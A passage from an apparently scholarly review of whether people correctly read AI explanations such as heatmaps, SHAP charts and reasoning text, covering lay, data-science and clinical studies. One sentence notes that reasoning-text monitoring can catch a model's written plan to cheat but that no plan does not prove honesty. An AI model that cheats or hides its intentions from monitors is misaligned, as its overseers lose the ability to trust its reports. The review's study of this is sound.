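Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, usually colour blindness. They judged the predictions about as accurately as the other participants but were less confident and reported more effort. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person without an impairment would be more confident about 65% of the time. Both groups' accuracy was close to chance, so the lower confidence was more realistic. The participants with an impairment may have doubted their answers because they had trouble seeing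 the colours.

Cividis didn't help, as the difference in confidence between the groups was larger with Cividis than with blue-white-red. It was largest with Coolwarm. But the p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are much too high for the stated number of participants and would fit about a quarter as many, so the comparison between colour schemes is unreliable.

### Telling correct outputs from wrong ones

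Participants in the HIVE study accepted predictions in much the same way. Kim and colleagues hid the labels, showed participants only the photo and the explanation, and asked whether the prediction seemed correct. The table compares their Grad-CAM results with those of Labarta and colleagues, who used three heatmap methods.

| Share of predictions that people accepted | Labarta and colleagues | HIVE, birds | HIVE, everyday photos |
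|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 69.6% | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| AI was wrong | 66.8% | 67.2% | 55.2% |

For the bird images, participants' average confidence was 2.9 when the AI was right and 2.8 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. But the study had no group without explanations, because the labels were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may have assumed from the start that an AI is usually right. The results show that the maps did little to correct such an assumption.

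In a harder task, people saw four maps of the same photo, each for a different label, and had to pick the correct label. For bird photos, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 26.4% of the time when it hadn't. Guessing would give 25%. For everyday photos, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The maps were therefore less useful for finding the correct label when the network was wrong.

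People can sometimes detect an AI's mistakes from what they know about the case. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that people making decisions with an AI's help could tell to some extent when it was right or wrong. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to this ability.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

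Most people think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate their understanding of various devices and natural phenomena before and after explaining them or answering questions about them. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures such as baking, or the plots of films.

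*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four suspected causes. People overestimate how well they remember what they saw. They mistake being able to name the parts of something for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, and they rarely practise giving one. Heatmaps seem particularly likely to encourage the confusion about parts, because a reader who can name the head and the collar may feel that they know how the network recognises dogs. Learners may also defend a simplified belief with arguments that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, calls "knowledge shields".

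To test for the illusion, Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine lending money through a website. An AI made of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's risk of missing a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with a cell coloured red if SHAP indicated that its value raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. Forty people took part in a video call with a researcher, and 107 did so alone online. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the attributes. The table shows the average ratings.

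| Stage | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the AI would predict. On average, people with a researcher got 2.85 right and people by themselves got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

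Writing an explanation significantly reduced people's ratings of their own understanding only when a researcher was present. People with a researcher spent 11 minutes writing, while those working alone spent seven and may not have tried hard enough to discover the gaps in their knowledge. Taking the test did not significantly reduce ratings in either group, and people working alone became less sure only when they saw their results. In HIVE, too, average ratings of understanding barely changed during the task, from 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5, then fell to 3.5 once people saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

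Six of the people who worked with a researcher thought aloud, and their comments suggest how a gap can go unnoticed. When the table showed something unexpected, they looked for a simple rule to help them remember it. Some later relied on these rules, and on the colours they remembered, to write down how the AI worked. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, which left out another attribute that also mattered.

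Explanations account for only a small part of the inflated ratings. People working alone gave themselves 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and the coloured table added just 0.42. The study is stronger evidence that people's first ratings change easily than that their final ratings are accurate, because the final ratings may have been too low. Six of the questions required people to place the AI's estimate in a band 20 percentage points wide, so someone could know which attributes mattered most and still choose the wrong band. Among people working alone, even those with five correct answers, well above chance, lowered their ratings.

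### Feeling able to predict a system

Perceived understanding is vague, so people's ratings of it may not match their test scores because the two measure different things. To address this, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked people whether they felt able to predict a system and compared their answers with how well they predicted it. Their questionnaire has six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", which people rate from 1 to 7.

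Two hundred people learned about a program that classified restaurant reviews by adding up a fixed positive or negative score for each word. Because the program used only these scores, explanations based on them were certain to be faithful. Participants saw 20 reviews with the program's decisions, half of which were wrong, and then predicted its decisions for new reviews. Some saw the scores as heatmaps, some saw them as bar charts, and some saw no explanation.

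The researchers added random noise to the word scores for two groups of 25 people. These groups predicted the program significantly less accurately, as expected when a program is less consistent, but they felt no less able to predict it. They had seen no explanations, so this result concerns people's awareness of their own ability in general rather than how they read heatmaps. With such small groups, the study could also have missed a modest drop in how people rated their ability.

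In a study by Schuff and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict what the program would do than people who saw bar charts, but their predictions were no more accurate. The researchers can't tell whether the heatmaps increased this feeling or the bar charts reduced it. But heatmaps made people trust the program less than bar charts or no explanation did.

The correlation between how predictable people found the program and how well they predicted it was only 0.05. When the researchers controlled for trust and other factors, people who felt better able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. These two effects probably cancel out in the simple correlation, because people who found the program predictable also tended to trust it. Trust may have led to worse predictions because the program misclassified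 phrases such as "Wasn't good" as positive, so anyone who expected it to be right would often predict its answer incorrectly.

Ratings were more informative in an earlier test with 200 people, in which a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. People gave lower ratings when the examples were sparse or inconsistent. Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers of reviews had their own opinion about whether each review was positive and mistook that opinion for knowledge of the program, which they couldn't do with meaningless shapes. This would be belief projection, and it would explain why people don't notice they are doing it. But inconsistency may also have been easier to spot among a few shapes than among 20 sentences, only two of which appeared twice.

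### Easy to read and easy to misread

Readers can find an explanation easy even when they misread it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, the explanations people found easiest were those whose stated content they understood well but whose unstated content they misjudged. For example, it is easy to see that a dog's head is red on a heatmap. Assuming that the network used the ears also takes no effort, so readers can't tell from the ease alone that the assumption is unsafe.

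Some readers do notice that something is missing. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), people discussed heatmaps from an AI that identifies birds. One participant said, "it's very easy, it hits you right away", but also found the heatmaps unsatisfying because they didn't explain "why". This participant would have seemed satisfied in a questionnaire that covered only ease.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* compared ratings with accuracy for four kinds of explanation. A hundred people had to identify which of four goals, such as surviving or eating dots, an AI was pursuing in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

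| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease (1–5) | Perceived understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next move described in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next move and the video almost equally, although they were right roughly half as often with the description. They rated the forecast lowest but did better with it than with the description or the heatmap.

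Confidence in individual answers predicted accuracy better, but only for the video. Accuracy with the video rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident, excluding five answers at the bottom of the scale. With heatmaps, people were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers and got 24% of those right. With the description of the next move, they did worst when they were most confident.

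Ratings can also rank explanations in the wrong order. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found a transparent explanation of an algorithm more understandable than Shapley values, the kind of score that SHAP produces, but did better on a test of understanding when given the Shapley values. They also wrongly believed that Shapley values showed how to change the outcome.

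### When ratings carry information

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from the alien experiments, in which people rated questions that took longer to answer as harder. Lage and colleagues collected these ratings before people learned whether they were right. Each additional cognitive chunk raised the difficulty rating by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

The ratings may have reflected mistakes as well as time. In the clinical experiment on chunks, verification questions took about 16 seconds longer than simulation questions, and counterfactual questions about nine seconds longer. Yet people rated the counterfactual questions as harder than the verification questions, and got them wrong most often. So they had some sense of which kind of question was giving them trouble, though they may not have known which of their answers were wrong.

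Baer and colleagues also found that, with perfect maps, people's accuracy correlated with their five ratings, including perceived understanding, at 0.28 to 0.43. Even the strongest of these correlations explained less than a fifth of the variance in accuracy. With less accurate maps, most of the correlations were close to zero. The ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.65 to 0.83, so people seem to have based all five on one general impression of the explanation.

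The near-zero correlations at 70% and 55% overlap are only weak evidence against self-reports, because scores in these groups varied only slightly more than they would if everyone had guessed, and no rating can predict who will guess well. The same applies to people with perfect maps who scored below 80%, whose ratings were also unrelated to their accuracy. The results at 85% are stronger evidence, because some people in that group had worked out how to predict the AI and others hadn't, yet most of their ratings bore almost no relation to their scores.

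The alien rules, the perfect maps and the videos all gave people a reasonable chance of finding the answer. People who fail to find it there may get stuck, and they can report that. But a reader who assumes that red on the head means the ears mattered never gets stuck. This would explain why self-reports work best for explanations that contain what the reader needs, and worst where readers are most likely to make out-of-scope inferences.

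Researchers can therefore use ratings of ease to find out where an explanation takes effort to follow, but not whether people understood it. Ratings of trust are an even poorer guide to understanding, since in the study of restaurant reviews the people who reported more trust made worse predictions. Confidence ratings are useful if researchers collect them for every answer and check whether people are right more often when they feel sure. People's ratings of their own understanding are hard to interpret without a test, and people may revise them only when they see their results.

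Most of these experiments also can't distinguish a misreading from a guess, because they required participants to answer every question. A more direct test would show people the map of the dog, ask whether the network used the ears and how sure they are, and include "the map does not show this" among the possible answers. Readers who chose that answer would have noticed the limit of the map. Those who answered "yes" and said they were sure would have misread the map without noticing.

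## Whether experts read explanations more accurately

Many participants in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online. In practice, the person looking at a heatmap is often a specialist, such as a radiologist examining a scan or an engineer checking a model before release. Specialists might make fewer mistakes than these participants did.

Whether experts read explanations more accurately depends on what they are experts in. *Subject expertise* is knowledge of what the model makes decisions about, and *method expertise* is knowledge of how models and explanations work. A vet who sees red on a dog's head in a heatmap knows dogs' heads well, but may not know that the software got the colours by covering parts of the photo with a grey square. A data scientist knows about the square, but may not be able to tell a husky from a malamute. *Help Me Help the AI* interviewed 20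 users of a bird identification app and grouped them by both kinds of expertise. People who knew a lot about AI wanted more explanation than most others, but the interviews covered what people wanted, not how accurately they read explanations.

The four views predict different benefits from each kind of expertise.

| View | Knowing the subject | Knowing the method |
|---|---|---|
| Too much work | Helps a little, because the terms are familiar | Helps, because the reader needn't look up what the scores mean |
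| Belief projection | Could do harm, because experts have firmer expectations | Helps readers who remember that models don't reason like people |
| Missing information | Doesn't reveal what the network used | Reveals that something is missing, but not what it is |
| Poor fit with the task | Helps with judging the case | Helps with judging the model |

One surprising prediction is that subject expertise could make people read explanations less accurately. A vet can think of many more features of a dog's head than other people can, and so has more ways to explain a red patch on a heatmap.

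The question has legal consequences in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and programs that screen job applicants. Companies must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't specify whether they should know more about medicine or about models. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

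### Data scientists who took the charts at face value

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP. The other six used a *generalized additive model*, or GAM, which adds up one curve per attribute, so people can view each curve on a chart. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

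The researchers planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants expressed some doubt about this. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names. Participants typically found two or three of the six problems in the test, yet on average they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

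One participant saw the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was accurate, because the model had learned to give 38-year-olds higher predictions. The participant mistook a fact about the model for a fact about people's incomes, much as a reader of the dog heatmap might conclude that a collar is a good sign of a dog.

The researchers then surveyed another 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same model and charts. They asked what the score on each chart's axis meant.

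| Description of the score | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one attribute | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last group often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. These figures may understate the participants' ability, since someone can pick out the longest bar without being able to define its units. Participants may also not have bothered to write a careful definition in a long online survey.

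The researchers gave about half of the participants charts with the attributes' names rearranged, so that the least important attributes appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't ignored the charts altogether. But they were just as confident in the explanations as people with the real charts, and just as willing to deploy the model. One of them wrote that it made "actual sense" that a person's degree, full-time job, marriage and race indicated a high income. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants thought the model was ready for use.

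This looks like belief projection by people who work with models. A scrambled chart seemed reasonable to them because they could explain it with a plausible story about incomes. They probably knew more than most people about how models can go wrong, but they also had everyday beliefs about who earns a lot.

People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, were better at answering multiple-choice questions about the charts. Seven measures of people's background together accounted for about 27% of the variation in accuracy. More experienced people were also less willing to deploy the model. But experience was only weakly correlated with lower confidence in the explanations. Kaur and colleagues call the correlation of −0.17 strong, although it accounts for about 3% of the variation. One person with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the scrambled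 charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the jump in income around age 38.

The participants' confidence in understanding the charts was a better guide to their accuracy than lay readers' confidence was in most of the earlier experiments. It had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which were about things the charts did show, such as which attribute ranked third. As with the alien rules, people may be better at judging their own understanding when the explanation contains the answer.

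Data scientists can also know things about explanations that lay readers rarely do. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that importance values from different methods aren't directly comparable. Someone who didn't know this would probably think that one of the two scores for the dog's head, 0.50 and 0.575, was wrong. But the data scientists did see a disagreement when two methods ranked the top attributes differently, which can also happen when neither method has made a mistake.

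Even experienced users may need instruction in a particular tool. Ten machine-learning practitioners in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tried a new tool, and most used it successfully to answer questions. But they struggled with some of the ideas behind it, such as how likely each class was before considering the evidence. The study recommends well-designed tutorials even for experts. In the income study, however, tutorials weren't enough for most people to explain the charts.

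### What explanations add to a doctor's accuracy

Researchers usually test doctors' diagnoses rather than their beliefs about the model. A doctor can misread a heatmap and still make the right diagnosis, so these tests detect only misreadings that affect the diagnosis. However, they do involve real experts doing tasks similar to their work.

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists examine 1,796 photos of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, without AI help, with an AI's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI help, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap.

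*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an AI model's predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

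Two more studies are about melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that doctors can mistake for a harmless mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians diagnosed magnified photos of skin. The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements.

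The table shows how accurate people were. The hospital study figures are people's results with an unbiased AI, and the figures for the ophthalmologists are the share of moderate or more serious cases they caught.

| Readers | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ophthalmologists | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 457 hospital clinicians | 73% | 76% | 77% |
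| 116 clinicians, melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |

In the first four studies, most of the improvement came from the AI's answer. The explanation added only one or two points, which was not statistically significant for the neurosurgeons or the 116 clinicians. The results agree with Müller's review, which found little convincing evidence that heatmaps help people classify images.

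With heatmaps, the ophthalmologists graded patients who had the disease more accurately but patients without it less accurately, a difference that their average hides. This may be because the software also colours some parts of a healthy retina, and a doctor may take the colour as a sign of damage. That would be a misreading, because the colours show what affected the AI's grade, even when that grade is "healthy". In a screening programme where most patients are healthy, even a small increase in the rate of false alarms could affect many people.

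The hospital study included three cases with deliberately biased predictions. According to the University of Michigan's account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians don't need to know about AI to see that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Yet the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, from 73% to about 62%, and Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not make up for the drop.

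Subject knowledge can help people notice that a model relies on something irrelevant, but it didn't help these clinicians do so. They may not have looked closely at the heatmaps, or may not have understood the colours. They weren't radiologists, so some may not have recognised what the heatmaps highlighted. The published results don't show which of these was the main problem.

Studies that leave out the AI's mistakes can't detect this danger. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed clinicians only correct advice. They acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications. In the review that describes the neurosurgeons, the reviewers rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

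### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

If heatmaps fail experts because they don't show why a patch is red, a system that gives the reason should do better. The melanoma studies tested such a system. Chanda and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that an ordinary heatmap can mislead specialists. If it highlights the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist examines that area, finds a suspicious feature, and assumes that the AI found the same one. The researchers call this an *interpretability gap*. Dermatologists know many possible signs of melanoma, so they have a good chance of finding something that seems to explain the colour.

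Their system closes the gap by naming the features. It looks for established signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and diagnoses the disease if it detects at least two. It then lists the signs in words and outlines the areas where it found them.

In the 2024 study, clinicians first diagnosed the photos without help, then with the AI's answers, and finally with explanations as well. When explanations were added, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Their agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5% across all cases, and from 63% to 67.9% when the AI was wrong. The second increase could be due to chance, but it is a reason to be careful about treating higher trust as a success.

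Clinicians also trusted the AI slightly more when its stated reasons matched the ones they had given in the first stage. Lay readers show the same tendency when they prefer highlights they would have chosen. But the correlation was only 0.087, counting cases where clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis, so matching reasons accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. This is weak evidence that projection has much influence on specialists.

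Specialists also have different expectations. On a scale from 0 (no reasons in common) to 1 (all the same), the average overlap in reasons for the same photo was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. An explanation designed to match what a dermatologist would say may therefore surprise many dermatologists.

The 2025 study had a better result, with accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with the AI's answers alone, a statistically significant difference. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 photos, so the average gain was about half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

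Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the improvement over 2024. The new system was more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. The software also showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, whereas the old version listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. If the shorter explanation caused the improvement, that would support the workload view, but the study can't separate the effects of the three changes.

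Some of the gain may have come from practice. The dermatologists saw the photos first with the AI's answers and later again with explanations, and no comparison group saw them twice without explanations. The researchers cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. That makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered the photos, but they may still have improved at the task in general.

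Eye tracking shows that dermatologists didn't simply accept the AI's answers. With explanations, their eyes stopped an average of 22.7 times per photo when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 times when they agreed. The same difference appeared without explanations. The dermatologists evidently looked harder when they disagreed, but eye movements can't show whether they understood why the AI had reached its answer.

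It is unclear whether the most experienced doctors benefit most from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about examining skin gained more from them, and those who rarely did such examinations lost the most accuracy. The correlation between experience and improvement was 0.2. The 2025 study found no correlation, but it measured years of work as a dermatologist rather than familiarity with this type of examination, and someone can work in dermatology for ten years without doing it often.

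### Radiologists who rejected the heatmaps

Some experts notice when a heatmap looks wrong. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) showed seven radiologists heatmaps of five scans. The heatmaps came from a model that diagnosed a group of muscle diseases and was right about 95% of the time. The radiologists had one to nine years of experience, and all had used AI decision support before.

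None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. They complained that red spilled outside the muscles and that some maps were "very broad and generic". Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two said they tended to distrust it.

The radiologists were right to be suspicious of the maps, though not necessarily for the reasons they gave. The researchers blurred parts of each scan, starting with either the areas the map marked as most important or those it marked as least important. If a map is faithful, the order should make a large difference to the model's output. The average difference was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so by this test the maps showed almost nothing about what the model relied on.

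The radiologists had instead compared the maps with their knowledge of anatomy. One wrote, "I would have expected the red area to be more symmetrical." That is a good reason to doubt that the map marks the disease. But a faithful map of a model that relied on something outside the muscles would have looked just as wrong to them. Telling an unfaithful map from a faithful map of a flawed model requires a test like the blurring one, which takes method expertise.

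Differences in their tasks may explain why these radiologists rejected an accurate model while the hospital clinicians followed biased ones. The radiologists had marked the diseased areas themselves and then had to assess the maps, so they were looking for faults. The clinicians had patients to diagnose, and the map was only one of several things to look at. Similarly, people caught the model's mistake about apartment prices once a warning drew their attention to the odd layout. Seven radiologists are too few to settle this, and the two groups also differed in training.

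Other clinicians have liked such explanations. The 2026 review that described the neurosurgeons also covers a survey of 97 clinicians, who found Grad-CAM maps easy to understand and rated them highly for trust. In *The Explainability Paradox* (Evans and Retzlaff, 2022), pathologists consulted about explanations for tissue images clearly preferred visual ones. But experts' preference for an explanation, like lay readers', is poor evidence that they read it correctly.

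### Which mistakes expertise prevents

People who know the explanation methods well make fewer mistakes about what a chart shows and what its numbers mean. Experienced data scientists answered more questions about the charts correctly, and nearly all of those interviewed knew not to compare scores from different methods. But the benefit is limited, since most people in the survey could not explain the scores, and many made up reasons to accept a strange result.

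Subject experts know enough to recognize when a highlighted area is medically irrelevant. This knowledge seems to help most when their task is to examine the explanation. The hospital study suggests that busy clinicians can't be relied on to use it while making a diagnosis. Expertise may also make one kind of misreading more convincing, because a specialist who finds a real sign of disease under the red patch has a better reason than a layperson to think the AI used it.

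Neither kind of expertise can supply information that is missing from the heatmap. A vet and a data scientist looking at the identical heatmaps from the three dog networks would both have to guess which network used the ears, though the data scientist would be more likely to realize it was a guess.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) suggests that some heatmaps offer little even to a trained reader. The researchers replaced human testers with a neural network and trained it to tell whether a dog-breed classifier had learned from wrongly labelled photos. The network was right more than 95% of the time when it received the classifier's predictions, but only 50 to 65% of the time when it received the photos and heatmaps instead, although the researchers tried several designs. They also looked at the heatmaps and couldn't see why they would help.

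A better program might have found a pattern that this one missed. But if the information isn't in the map, training won't help people find it. A company that wants overseers to interpret its system correctly, as Article 14 requires, may therefore have to change the explanation as well as train the people who read it.

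## Whether explanations in words are understood better

An explanation in words can describe what the model used and why it mattered, which a heatmap leaves out. A sentence such as "I looked for pointed ears" would distinguish the three dog networks with identical heatmaps.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write explanations of their own answers. In a *post-hoc explanation*, the model justifies an answer it has already given. In a *chain of thought*, also called reasoning text, it writes out steps before it answers.

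A written explanation is itself model output, so a model can write "I looked for pointed ears" regardless of what produced its answer. The sentence also reads like a person's account of their own thinking, which encourages readers to project their own beliefs onto the model. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's judgement were less likely to examine its reasoning, and they kept trusting the model when they missed a flaw.

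### Removing one sentence at a time

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. It used 30 texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote while solving 15 school maths problems.

They measured influence much as one measures it by covering parts of a photo. They deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence, the *target*, again. Sentence $c$ influenced target $t$ if

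$$M(q,\,s_{1:t-1}^{\neg c})\not\approx M(q,\,s_{1:t-1}),$$

where $M$ is the next sentence the model writes after the problem $q$ and the earlier sentences $s$, the mark $\neg c$ means that sentence $c$ is missing, and $\not\approx$ means that the two results differ in meaning. The model always chose the most probable next word, so chance couldn't cause a difference. Another language model scored how similar the two versions were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

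Each question showed a maths problem, the reasoning text up to the target, and four marked sentences. Exactly one of the four had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target began when that sentence was missing.

In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target sentence was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20."

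| Option | Sentence | Did deleting it change the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle." | No |
| B | "First, let me note down the information given." | No |
| C | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | Yes |
| D | "That's straightforward." | No |

The correct answer is C, but at least half of the participants chose A. Their choice seems sensible because nobody can work out Charleston's sheep without the fact in A. However, the text repeats that fact just before the target, so deleting A left a copy in place. When C was deleted, the model started a sentence about using Charleston's number to find Toulouse's. But an earlier sentence also mentions Seattle's 20 sheep, so by the same logic the model shouldn't have needed C either. A reader can't tell from the text why deleting C mattered when deleting A didn't.

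Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 such questions. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who took longer.

On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. These majority answers were correct 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to its results section. Only 40% is possible with 25 questions, because ten correct answers make 40% and eleven make 44%. If the majority answers were unrelated to the correct ones, ten or more would still match by chance about 7% of the time.

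The average of 29% also hides a large difference between the two models. People scored 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on texts by Qwen3, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The lower score suggests that many people shared the same wrong idea, as they did about the sheep. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few like the sheep question could account for the low score.

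### What the 29% does and does not show

The test measures whether removing a sentence changes the next sentence, not whether it changes the answer. In a question about a runner's weekly distance, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model's next sentence was about what to find first instead of the length of a sprint. Both routes could lead to the same total, so a participant who dismissed the remark as filler may have been right that it made no difference to the answer.

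The study also didn't include any reasoning written by people. Readers might do just as badly at guessing how a student's next sentence would change after someone erased an earlier one. So the failure could mean only that the task is hard, rather than that models use language in a way that is foreign to us, as Levy and colleagues conclude.

Many uses of reasoning text don't require knowing which sentence led to which. A teacher can check that 4 times 20 is 80 without knowing this. Someone monitoring a model for cheating can act on a written plan to cheat, although finding no such plan wouldn't prove that the model was honest. The result matters most to people who read the text to find out why the model gave its answer.

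In a later paper, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that reasoning text was never an explanation in the first place. They compare the model to someone whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The words have to keep the work going, but they don't have to record it. For instance, a program might write down the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, and use them to compute the next one:

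$$1\cdot14+1\cdot5+2\cdot2+5\cdot1+14\cdot1=42.$$

The program needs the list to compute 42, but the list doesn't contain the rule. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and the program would work just as well. This shows that useful notes can mislead a reader, but not that language models' notes usually do.

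In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues used a measure that avoids the problem with changed wording. They had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from each point in the text and recorded how often it reached its original final answer. A step's importance is how much that share changes from before the step to after it. In one geometry solution, two similar sentences each suggested there might be a mistake. One had no effect on the share, while the other, which uncovered a sign error, increased it from about 52% to 94%.

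Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Training a model for the task brought it close to that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but not on those that ended in a right one. So the text seems to reveal only part of what mattered, even when importance is defined as an effect on the final answer.

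Du and colleagues found that solutions to easy problems, including those from the collection that Levy and colleagues used, less often contained any step that clearly affected the answer. This work doesn't replicate the 2025 study, because no people took part, but it suggests that using harder problems would improve on that study by giving human readers more of these steps to find.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

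Readers who can't trace how a written explanation led to an answer may still learn enough from it to predict the model's answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it instead correctly says that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

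GPT-4 similarly answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no.

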